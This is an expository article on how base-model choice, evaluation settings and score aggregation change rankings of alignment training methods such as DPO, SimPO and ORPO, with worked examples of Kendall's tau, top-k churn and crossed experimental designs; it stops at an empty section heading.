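# How base model choice and score aggregation affect alignment benchmark rankings

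## What a benchmark ranking claims and how its stability is measured

A benchmark for language models is a set of test prompts and a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers run several models on the same prompts and rank them from best to worst. Alignment benchmarks test behaviour that developers try to train into models, such as refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, telling the truth and avoiding stereotypes. Companies and researchers use the ranking to choose a model to deploy or a training method to adopt, so even a small change in scores can change their decision if it changes the order.

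In image recognition, model rankings were more reliable than the scores themselves. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how popular models kept largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet, although their accuracies did not carry over between datasets. For that reason, the essay treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. It also warns that this stability does not extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks. Language models differ greatly in their training before they are tested, and these benchmarks have to merge unlike scores into a single ranking. A training method that outperforms others on one base model may do worse than them on another, and a different averaging rule may rank a different model first.

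### From responses to an order

A benchmark might contain 300 harmful requests. An evaluator puts each request in a prompt template, sends it to a model and collects the response. A scorer then labels each response as harmful or not. The scorer may be a person, a pattern-matching rule or a judge, which is a language model that classifies another model's responses. Counting the labels gives a metric, which is a single measured quantity. For example, if 12 of the 300 responses are labeled harmful, the harmful-response rate is 4%, where lower is better. If the benchmark has several metrics, the evaluator combines them into an aggregate score and ranks the models by that score.

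Each of these steps leaves the evaluator a choice. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, listed options they could trace to existing practice: four prompt templates; three decoding settings (always taking the most likely next word, or sampling at a lower or higher temperature, which controls how random the sampling is); and zero, three or five worked examples in the prompt. They scored in two ways, either extracting an answer from the model's free text or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answer options. Comparing probabilities doesn't use a decoding setting, so there are 36 free-text combinations and 12 probability-based ones, a total of 48 ways to run what a results table would usually present as one benchmark.

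### Pretraining, instruction tuning and alignment methods

In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes it behave more like an assistant.

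Alignment methods are training procedures meant to make a model follow instructions, preferences or safety rules. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining but applies it to responses that somebody has selected or written. Instruction tuning usually works this way, as does safety training on examples of good refusals.

Preference optimisation starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises, for a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋,

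−log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the preference signal. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the preferred response grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected one. The reference is normally the model that training starts from, so changing the starting model also changes the loss.

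Online reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it generates during training rather than on a fixed set. A reward model or an automatic check scores the responses, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. When the reward model is trained on human preference judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The base model is the model that one of these methods is applied to. Some authors reserve the term for models that have only been pretrained, but many alignment experiments start from a model that its developer has already instruction-tuned. The starting point matters enough that a results table should state it.

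### Three claims that one table can make

The following harmful-response rates are invented. They show two base models before training and after each of two alignment methods.

| Base model | Before training (%) | After method M (%) | After method N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, only pretrained | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Y, already instruction-tuned | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose one company releases X trained with N, and another releases Y trained with M. The claim that the second company's model is safer, at 2% against 8%, is about the released models, including their base models. The two companies' training can differ in every respect, but the test must use the same prompts, decoding, scorer and metric. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks 32 models in this way by how often attacks on them succeed, with GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B as the three safest. A buyer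 can use such a ranking, but it does not by itself identify why one model is safer than another, because released models differ in size, data and training all at once.

Models also differ in how well their training happened to prepare them for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the now common practice of including task-relevant data in pretraining. They show that this practice distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as cheating, since the test questions themselves need not leak.

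To show that method N works better than method M, a comparison has to hold the base model fixed, along with the training data, the optimiser and the test. Judged by the two released models, M looks four times as good as N, but N wins by 8% to 12% when both start from base model X, and M wins by 2% to 3% when both start from Y. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026, not the Li who led *SafetyRepro*) put the algorithms into one codebase and fixed the model family, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so that as far as possible only the loss function varied. His main test was grade-school mathematics, so the study is useful here as an example of good controls, not as evidence about safety.

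Even in this careful design, the methods did not train on the same data. Li's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used reference solutions, while his preference methods, such as DPO, used pairs of model-generated responses. A gap between SFT and DPO in his tables may therefore come from the loss, the data, or both, which is hard to avoid when the methods take different inputs. His base models were Qwen 2.5 models that had already been instruction-tuned, so his results may not hold for models that are only pretrained.

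The choice of starting model can also hide a difference between methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version, mainly on models whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. A follow-up experiment changed only the starting models, using the original releases of the same three. Ordinary DPO reduced harmful responses to zero or nearly zero in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, leaving the staged version almost nothing to improve. On Qwen3-8B, the largest difference between the two methods was 0.4 percentage points (5.3% against 4.9%). A reader who saw only this experiment might conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

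The table can also support a claim that training changes X more easily than Y. This requires holding the method, its data and its settings fixed while varying the base model, and comparing the change from before to after training rather than the final rate. The answer can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting rate. Under method M, the rate of harmful responses falls by 28 points for X and only 8 for Y, but that is a 70% reduction for X and an 80% reduction for Y.

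Several studies report differences of this kind between base models. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) finds that the same safety training improves pretrained models substantially more than their instruction-tuned versions. The paper attributes this to existing alignment, which makes the new behaviour harder to learn, and points to slower convergence and larger gradients on some instruction-tuned models. That may be right, but instruction-tuned models would also improve less if they had fewer failures left to remove. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a more general mechanism, in which pretrained models tend to keep their original distribution of outputs under later training.

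How easily a model changes also depends on the training data. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a safety dataset named STAR-1 helped a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 far more than it helped IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, and attributes the gap to the dataset's resemblance to the output of DeepSeek models. With other data, the two models might rank differently. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports changes from each base model rather than final scores. It found that fine-tuning preserved, improved or damaged safety depending on the combination of method and model, though only one of its pairwise contrasts reached statistical significance.

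### Measuring how far two rankings agree

To say how much a ranking moved, one compares it with another ranking of the same models. Most of the usual measures work on pairs. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair either keeps its order or reverses it. The reversal rate is the share that reverses. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered oppositely:

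τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2],

where C counts the pairs in the same order and D the reversed ones. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Without ties, τ equals 1 minus twice the reversal rate, so a τ of 0.8 means that one pair in ten has changed places.

Kendall's τ gives a reversal at the top of a ranking the same weight as one at the bottom, so it can be high even when the winner changes. If one ranking is A, B, C, D and another is A, C, B, D, only B and C reverse among the six pairs, and τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If two rankings of ten models differ only in the order of the first two, one pair in 45 reverses, and τ = (44 − 1)/45 = 0.96. The second comparison looks far more stable, although only there does the winner change.

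*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) accounts for ties by giving each pair of models a value of +1, −1 or 0 in each ranking, where 0 means a tie. To get τ, it multiplies each pair's two values, sums the products over all pairs, and divides by a factor that accounts for the zeros. This version is called τ-b, and it equals the formula above when no models tie.

Spearman's ρ uses positions in place of pairs. If d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, then without ties

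ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Spearman's ρ squares the differences in rank, so one model that falls five places counts for more than five models that each move by one. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reports ρ and pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a predicted ranking orders correctly. Without ties, that accuracy is 1 minus the reversal rate.

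Neither τ nor ρ reveals whether the leaders have changed. For this, Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, use top-k churn: the share of the k best models in one ranking that are missing from the k best in the other. They compared 16 systems that convert page images into text, a task outside alignment, on digital pages and on scans of the same pages. The system in first place fell to sixth. A recount from the printed positions gives 12 reversed pairs out of 120 and agrees with the published τ of 0.80; five of the 12 involve the former leader. (Elsewhere the published figures fit together less well. One comparison has a τ of 0.40, which implies 30% of pairs reversed, beside a printed reversal rate of 25.8%.)

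| Comparison | Pairs reversed | τ | ρ | Top-1 churn | Top-3 churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten models, first two swap | 1 of 45 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 document systems, digital and scanned pages | 12 of 120 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.33 |

Churn doesn't measure order within the top group, so the swap between first and second among ten models doesn't affect it at k = 3. It seems sensible to report τ for the whole list and churn for the places that somebody will act on. The top place can change with the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked some 55 models on every combination of four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The 70 combinations produced six different winners.

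τ is an imprecise measure of stability when there are few models. With three models and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so reversing one pair changes it by about 0.67. Even with 16 systems, Afolabi and Lee found a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.95 around the τ of 0.80 when they resampled the systems.

τ is a usable summary for larger sets of models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 pretrained and instruction-tuned models on 24 benchmarks of knowledge, language and reasoning. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released, which means that the two benchmarks ranked roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. When every model first received the same fine-tuning for each benchmark, the average τ rose to 0.76, and the share of pairs in opposite orders fell to about 12%. The two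 sets of rankings measure different things, the models as they are and the models after equal preparation. None of the benchmarks measured safety, so it remains open whether equal preparation would increase agreement between safety rankings as much.

### Random error and choice of procedure

Two rankings can disagree because of random error or because the evaluators measured in different ways. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 10% of all requests of a certain kind. On 300 requests drawn at random, the standard error of its measured rate (the typical size of the random error) is about 1.7 percentage points, so two models whose true rates differ by one point will often rank in the wrong order. Four times as many requests would halve the standard error, and with enough requests the models would reliably rank in the correct order.

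Testing more requests does not resolve a disagreement caused by differences in procedure. If model A is safer under one prompt template and model B is safer under another, the correct ranking depends on the template, and a larger test only makes each ranking more certain. The evaluator has to justify one template or report results for both.

Li and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied the evaluation procedure, using three released instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, one model in a pair ranked higher in 23 of the 48 configurations, and the other ranked higher in at least as many. On XSTest, which measures refusal of harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. Five of the six still appeared when they excluded the two options least grounded in standard practice, a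 step-by-step reasoning template and the higher sampling temperature.

They also varied the questions while holding the procedure fixed. On three random subsets, each with 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, the order of the models stayed the same in all four configurations they checked, apart from one tie. This suggests that procedure is the larger problem, but the check is mild because subsets that large overlap heavily, and scores on them vary only about half as much as scores on new question sets of the original size would. Reversals are also counted equally whether the lead is one question in 295 or fifty, so some of the 23 reversals may come from models that are nearly level.

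*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) uses repetition to separate the two causes in rankings of models that turn text into numerical vectors. It rewrites the test texts in various ways, such as expanding or translating them, and produces each rewriting three times. Rankings from repeated runs of the same rewriting agreed more closely than rankings from before and after rewriting, so chance in the rewriting was not the main reason the order changed.

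Random error has several sources, and each requires a different kind of additional data. More prompts reduce the error from the choice of prompts, and repeated sampling reduces the error from randomly generated responses. When the claim concerns a training method, results also vary with the training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. More training runs can average out this variation, but more test questions cannot remove it. Li found that a bug in data-loading code had made repeats of his supervised and preference-training runs identical whatever the seed. After the fix, two DPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model gave a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points.

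## Testing alignment methods on several base models

A comparison on one base model shows which alignment method worked best on that model. Researchers have to repeat the comparison on other base models to find out whether the ranking holds. Two recent studies did this and were controlled well enough to help explain why rankings change. Each measured mathematics or general helpfulness, and there is less evidence from safety metrics.

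### One model family at four sizes

Li built his comparison, called OXRL after its codebase, on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He tested eight algorithms and reports about 240 training runs in all. Five of the algorithms learn from a fixed dataset: SFT, DPO and three relatives of DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label for each response, so the responses don't have to come in pairs. SimPO does without the reference model. Its loss is

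−log σ( (β/|y₊|) log π(y₊|x) − (β/|y₋|) log π(y₋|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ is a margin by which the preferred response has to lead. The remaining three algorithms are forms of online reinforcement learning, which Li ran only on the two smallest models.

All training used problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The main test used the 1,319 held-out problems from the same set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five methods that Li also ran at 7 billion parameters (7B).

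| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5B the order is SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO. At 7B it is SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT. Li calls this a complete reversal, which slightly overstates it. Nine of the ten pairs change places, but IPO stays above KTO, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Someone who chose a method on the 1.5B model and then applied it at 7B would have picked the worst of the five. (The best method at 1.5B was in fact one of the online ones, SGRPO, at 58.0%. Li didn't run it on the larger models, so its place there is unknown.)

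Part of the reversal comes from answer formats. The scores in the table count an answer only if the model writes it in the expected form. Li also reports scores under a lenient rule that accepts the number elsewhere in the response. Under that rule, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7B, DPO leads, and τ between the two sizes is −0.2. SFT still goes from first to last, so that part of the finding is more robust.

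Format matters even more at 3B. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. SFT and DPO raised its strict score, but SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered its lenient score by around 20 points, to between 40.6% and 44.3%.

Li changed the training technique along with the model size. He trained all the weights of the smaller models, but at 7B he used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. To check whether this explained the reversal, he repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA. The SFT and SimPO scores barely changed, and DPO's score rose by 1.6 points, less than the gap between its two fully trained runs. Li concludes that size is the more likely cause. However, he could not run full training at 7B on his hardware, and the 3B model fails mostly on format, which makes it hard to detect an effect of LoRA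 there.

The 7B scores also come from very few runs, because a data-loading fault made Li's repeats identical. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data, uses seed 0 unless the program sets a different one. After fixing the fault, Li retrained the five methods at 1.5B, three times each. The methods ranked in the same order, but DPO's average score was 49.1%, down from 51.2%, and SimPO's was 38.7%, down from 43.4%. Both old scores were outside the range of the three new runs.

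At 3B he repeated only DPO with two seeds. One run scored 16.5% and the other 12.4%, on either side of KTO's single run at 15.3%. He reports no new runs at 7B, so each score there comes from one training run. Another seed could plausibly swap SimPO and DPO, which are 2 points apart, or IPO and KTO, which are 1.1 apart. Swapping IPO and KTO would make the ranking reversal complete.

### Twenty variants of one loss function

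Researchers have proposed many modifications of DPO, usually with evidence that the new version is better. Li trained ordinary DPO and 19 variants on the 1.5B model, with five seeds each, and compared each variant with ordinary DPO. Because 19 tests could produce false positives, he applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. A variant counted as different only if its p-value was below about 0.0026.

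No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model, had the highest average, but its 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant (p = 0.013).

Li advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO. That may be reasonable, but his test is too small to show that the variants are equivalent. He states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. The standard error of ORPO's lead, calculated from his own figures, is about 1.05 points, so the test would usually miss a true one-point difference. His appendix also reports that 12 of the 20 variants finished all five runs with exactly the same loss, as the seed fault would produce. This is hard to reconcile with the non-zero spread of accuracy that the appendix lists for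 every variant.

Li measured almost no difference between methods outside GSM8K, the task in the training data. At 1.5B, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where they ranged from 26.5% for DPO to 27.0% for SFT. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of one such score is about 0.6 points, so the order on MATH means very little. The same models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5% on three tests of general reasoning, compared with 59.3% before training.

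### A study that tuned the methods for each base model

Li used one learning rate for every method and model size, and one fixed setting of each method's other constants. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) searched for good settings separately on each base model. It compared eight direct alignment algorithms, which learn from preference data without a separate reward model. Four (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning their loss depends on the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The other four are pointwise, meaning they push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down independently.

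The team used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for instruction following, and Qwen 2.5 at 7B and 14B for mathematics. All were pretrained models and first went through the same SFT stage. The team then tried at least six values of the constant β for most methods, each with three or four learning rates.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard were the tests of instruction following. In both, a judge compares each response with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of wins. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise method on Mistral 7B.

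A permutation test gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, for such a clean split, because only one of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four puts the best four in the first group. On Llama 3.2 3B, the results were mixed and the confidence intervals overlapped.

The best pairwise method varied by base model and benchmark. ORPO did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, IPO led on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, while SimPO led on Arena-Hard. DPO had the highest mathematics average on both Qwen models, though it led by only 0.01 points on the 14B model. Broad findings about a type of loss seem to carry over between base models better than findings about a single method.

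The two Qwen models also allow a direct comparison with Li's reversal. Six of the 28 pairs of methods switch order between 7B and 14B, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.57. Several of these switches involve near-ties, as three of the pointwise methods score within 0.03 points of each other at 14B. A larger model from the same family therefore doesn't necessarily reverse the ranking.

On GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 7B, SimPO ranked first of five methods in Li's study and last of eight in that of Gorbatovski and colleagues. The studies used different starting models (instruction-tuned in one, only pretrained in the other), training data, answer sampling and hyperparameters. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 throughout, a γ/β ratio of 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite the SimPO paper as recommending a ratio of 0.5, and their best β on Qwen 2.5 7B was 20. SimPO's poor results on Li's small models may therefore come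 from unsuitable hyperparameters, and a search at each size could have produced a milder reversal or none.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven different amounts of the SFT data, from 1% to 100%, then applied each alignment method to all seven models. When SFT used 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, the pointwise method ASFT beat SimPO and ORPO, although it was weak on the model trained on all the SFT data. Above 5%, the pairwise methods generally led. The architecture and pretraining were identical throughout, so changing the amount of SFT data was enough to change the ranking.

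On Llama 3.1 8B, the team tried only one learning rate for SimPO but three or four for the other methods. They also chose settings by AlpacaEval score and then reported results on the same test, which favours methods with more settings to try. However, averaging each method's three best settings gave the same split between pairwise and pointwise methods at 8B.

### New methods and their rivals on other families

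Papers that introduce a method often test it on a second or third base model to show that its advantage is general. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained models on the best two of several ranked responses instead of on one preferred and one rejected response. The table lists win rates in per cent on three instruction-tuned base models, with their main variant, Mallows-RMJ-PO-Top-2, shortened to "Top-2".

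| Base model | Metric | Top-2 | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval, raw | 53.0 | 40.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 37.2 | 32.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval, raw | 59.8 | 56.1 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 55.6 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Arena-Hard | 60.9 | 59.9 | 57.4 |
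| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval, raw | 37.6 | 19.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 29.6 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 16.9 | 16.8 | 19.3 |

The new method has the highest raw AlpacaEval win rate on all three base models, but a different method has the highest length-controlled win rate on each. Tang and Feng write that their method consistently outperforms the baselines, which is true for the raw win rate but not for every metric. The method also learns from more information per prompt than DPO and SimPO do, so its lead can't be attributed to the loss function alone.

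The ranking of the two older methods, DPO and SimPO, reverses more clearly. DPO beats SimPO on all three metrics with Gemma but loses on all three with Mistral. The gaps in raw win rate are 8.9 and 10.2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Random choice of prompts can't explain a swing that large. Chance in training might explain some of it, but the main tables don't report repeated training runs that would show how much.

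In other experiments, DPO and SimPO score nearly the same. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) reports length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for four Qwen and Llama models. DPO leads SimPO by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 points on three of them and trails by 0.2 on the fourth, a reversal too small to be very informative.

Alignment methods can also score almost the same on one base model but not on another. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares methods with and without a reference model on two 8-billion-parameter models, by how often the trained model favours the preferred response. On one, the methods without a reference scored 50.4% to 51.2% and those with one scored 47% to 48%. On the other, every method scored between 49.0% and 49.6%. According to the paper, the second model already matched the preference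 data after SFT, so training changed it little. A frozen reference therefore stayed close to the current model and did no harm. This explanation fits the results, but all these accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this is a weak test of any method.

Sometimes a method fails on one base model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), ORPO barely changed SmolLM-3B's score, from 4.84 to 4.70, but cut Llama-3.2-3B's from 6.33 to 2.12. Llama's score fell in all eight task categories, from mathematics to role play. This looks more like a failed run, or settings that didn't suit the model, than a modest difference in how well ORPO works. Averaging over base models would hide this failure but still let it determine ORPO's rank.

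### Comparisons with safety metrics

Safety comparisons of these methods often use one base model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) applied DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO to LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a form of online reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. All four methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. The safety score combined answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones and a general harmlessness rating. PPO and DPO scored highest, and ORPO was the weakest, especially on prompts unlike those in training.

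The shared checkpoint and data make this a fair comparison for LLaMA-7B, and the judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety labels. But results from one base model can't show that PPO and DPO are safer in general. ORPO's last place may also depend on the training recipe. Janiak and colleagues describe ORPO as optimising its preference term together with the SFT loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ORPO with and without that loss on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been through SFT. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 13.4% with the SFT loss and 24.1% without it. That score measures helpfulness, so it is unclear whether removing the SFT loss would also improve ORPO's safety.

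Research on harmful fine-tuning comes closer to a full comparison across base models. In this setting, an attacker trains a released model on harmful examples to undo its safety training, and developers try to prepare the model beforehand so that the attack fails. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests six such defences on four base models and scores the harmfulness of the results. Continued training raised harmfulness in all 72 defended runs, by an amount that depended on the base model, the defence and the attacker's learning rate. On Llama-3.1, at one of the learning rates, the defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one. Ranking the six defences there would mean ordering them by differences too small to matter, even if they differed usefully elsewhere.

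*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) tests whether a defence against one risk makes another worse, using a wider set of 32 defended models. It compares each model with its own undefended base model over five runs with matched seeds. For four cases in which another risk increased, the study also fine-tuned the base model on harmless mathematics to check whether any further training would have the same effect. Some of the 32 models come from a controlled experiment on three base models from the Llama and Gemma families. The rest are checkpoints that other researchers released, covering 11 strategies on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Comparing each checkpoint with its base model is a sound way to measure what its defence changed, but it does not allow a fair comparison of the 11 strategies, because a strategy that its developers released on only one base model has no result on the others.

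### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher applies every method to every base model. With five methods and four base models, there are 20 combinations, and each needs at least one training run. All combinations use the same test, and the training data are as similar as the methods allow.

Each combination of method and base model should also get equal tuning effort, meaning the same number of trial runs, with settings chosen on prompts that are not in the final test. The best settings may still differ. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO's best learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ on Llama 3.1 8B and 3 × 10⁻⁷ on Mistral 7B. Using one rate for both would have handicapped DPO on at least one of them, and the result could have been mistaken for a real difference between the base models. Equal tuning takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days,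 while Li's whole study, with smaller models and less data, took about 235 GPU-hours.

The score from such a design splits into parts. For method i on base model j in training run r,

score_ijr = μ + m_i + b_j + (mb)_ij + e_ijr.

Here μ is the overall average, m_i is how much method i adds on average across base models, and b_j is how much better or worse base model j does on average across methods. The interaction (mb)_ij is how much better or worse method i does on base model j than those averages predict. The error e_ijr is random variation from the training run and the test.

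When two methods share a base model, the base model term b_j cancels, so only the interaction and the error can reverse their order. In the previous section's invented table, method N was better than M by 4 points on X and worse by 1 point on Y, so N looks better by 1.5 points on average. The interaction is the difference between these two gaps, 5 points, which is larger than the average advantage.

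With one run per combination of method and base model, an interaction between the two can't be distinguished from run-to-run error. If two methods swap ranks between base models, either the models respond differently to them or one run was unlucky. Repeated runs separate these explanations, and the error can be large. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), one defence kept 20% of its refusals after an attack in its first run and 40% in an identical second run. The study's three defences differed by 12.5 points on its measure of resilience, but runs of the same defence differed by about 9, so the paper does not rank the defences on that measure.

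A researcher can test for an interaction with a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether a statistical model with the interaction term fits better than one without it by more than chance would explain. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used this test with seven base models and five tasks in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. "Alignment" in the title refers to how much different methods of tracing a model's output to its training data agree, not to safety, but the same test would work for alignment methods.

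### Averaging over base models

Suppose a new method raises a safety score by 6, 4 and 5 points on three base models and lowers it by 3 on a fourth. The four changes average +3 points and have a standard deviation of 4.1, so the standard error of the average is 4.1/√4, or about 2.0. With only four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way (from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom), which gives a range of about −3.5 to 9.5. On this evidence, the method could help a typical base model a great deal or harm it.

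Adding base models would narrow the interval much more than adding prompts, which would help only a little. If each of the four gains has a standard error of 2 points from the choice of prompts, that accounts for 4 of the 16.7 units of variance among the gains. The other 12.7 come from differences between base models or between training runs, so even with unlimited prompts the interval would still run from −2.7 to 8.7.

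| Claim and data | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These four base models only | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Base models like these four | 2.0 | −3.5 to 9.5 |
| The same, with unlimited prompts | 1.8 | −2.7 to 8.7 |
| Sixteen base models with the same average and spread | 1.0 | 0.8 to 5.2 |

The interval in the top row is for the narrower claim that these four trained models improved on average. Differences between the models are part of that result, so only the prompts add uncertainty. A company that will use exactly these models could rely on this interval, but a researcher who recommends the method for other base models needs the one in the second row.

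Tang and Feng's method beat DPO in raw AlpacaEval win rate by 12.8, 3.7 and 17.7 points on the three base models, an average lead of 11.4 points. The same calculation gives a 95% interval of about −6 to 29 points for the average lead on similar base models, which includes zero. Winning on all three models is encouraging, but three are too few to estimate reliably how much the lead varies.

These intervals assume that the base models are a random sample from some population, but researchers pick models that are popular, free to download and small enough to train. Models from one family also tend to share much of their data and training recipe, so four sizes of Qwen provide less independent evidence than four models from different developers. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

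### Choosing base models and limiting the claim

The choice of base models should depend on where the method will be used. Someone aligning a 7B model learns little from Li's 1.5B ranking, and Li advises testing at the size of the intended model. A method for pretrained models should be tested on pretrained models, since earlier instruction tuning can change the ranking. To support a general claim, testing several model families is more useful than testing several sizes of one family, though testing two sizes in each of three families would show both kinds of variation. None of the studies in this section trained a model above 14 billion parameters, so their rankings may not hold for much larger models.

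Base models also need room to improve. The researcher can run a short trial before the main experiment to identify models that already refuse nearly every harmful request, and should settle the list of base models before seeing how the methods compare.

With a limited budget, it usually pays to spread the training runs over more base models. Let B be the number of base models and R the number of runs of each method on each one. The variance of the average difference between two methods is then

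σ²_B/B + σ²_R/(BR),

where σ_B is the standard deviation of the true difference across base models and σ_R is that of the chance variation between runs. For a fixed total BR, the second part is constant and the first shrinks as B grows. If σ_B is 4 points and σ_R is 2, then twelve runs per method give a standard error of 2.1 points on four base models with three runs each, and 1.3 on twelve base models with one run each. Some combinations still need repeats, or the researcher can't tell an interaction from an unlucky run.

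A claim should be limited to one model family if all the base models tested came from that family. Li's result therefore covers instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K. A claim should also be narrower when the ranking of methods changes between families by more than chance would explain, as it does for DPO and SimPO on Gemma and Mistral. Reporting that SimPO did better on Mistral-7B-Instruct and DPO did better on Gemma-2-9B-it is then more useful than reporting either method's average.

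A low score alone does not justify leaving a base model out of the results, because anyone planning to use the method on a similar model would need that result most. In the four-model example, leaving out the loss of 3 points raises the average gain to 5 and moves the interval to between 2.5 and 7.5, which would look like a clear success. A fault in that training run could justify repeating it.

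## Separating the effect of alignment training from the starting model

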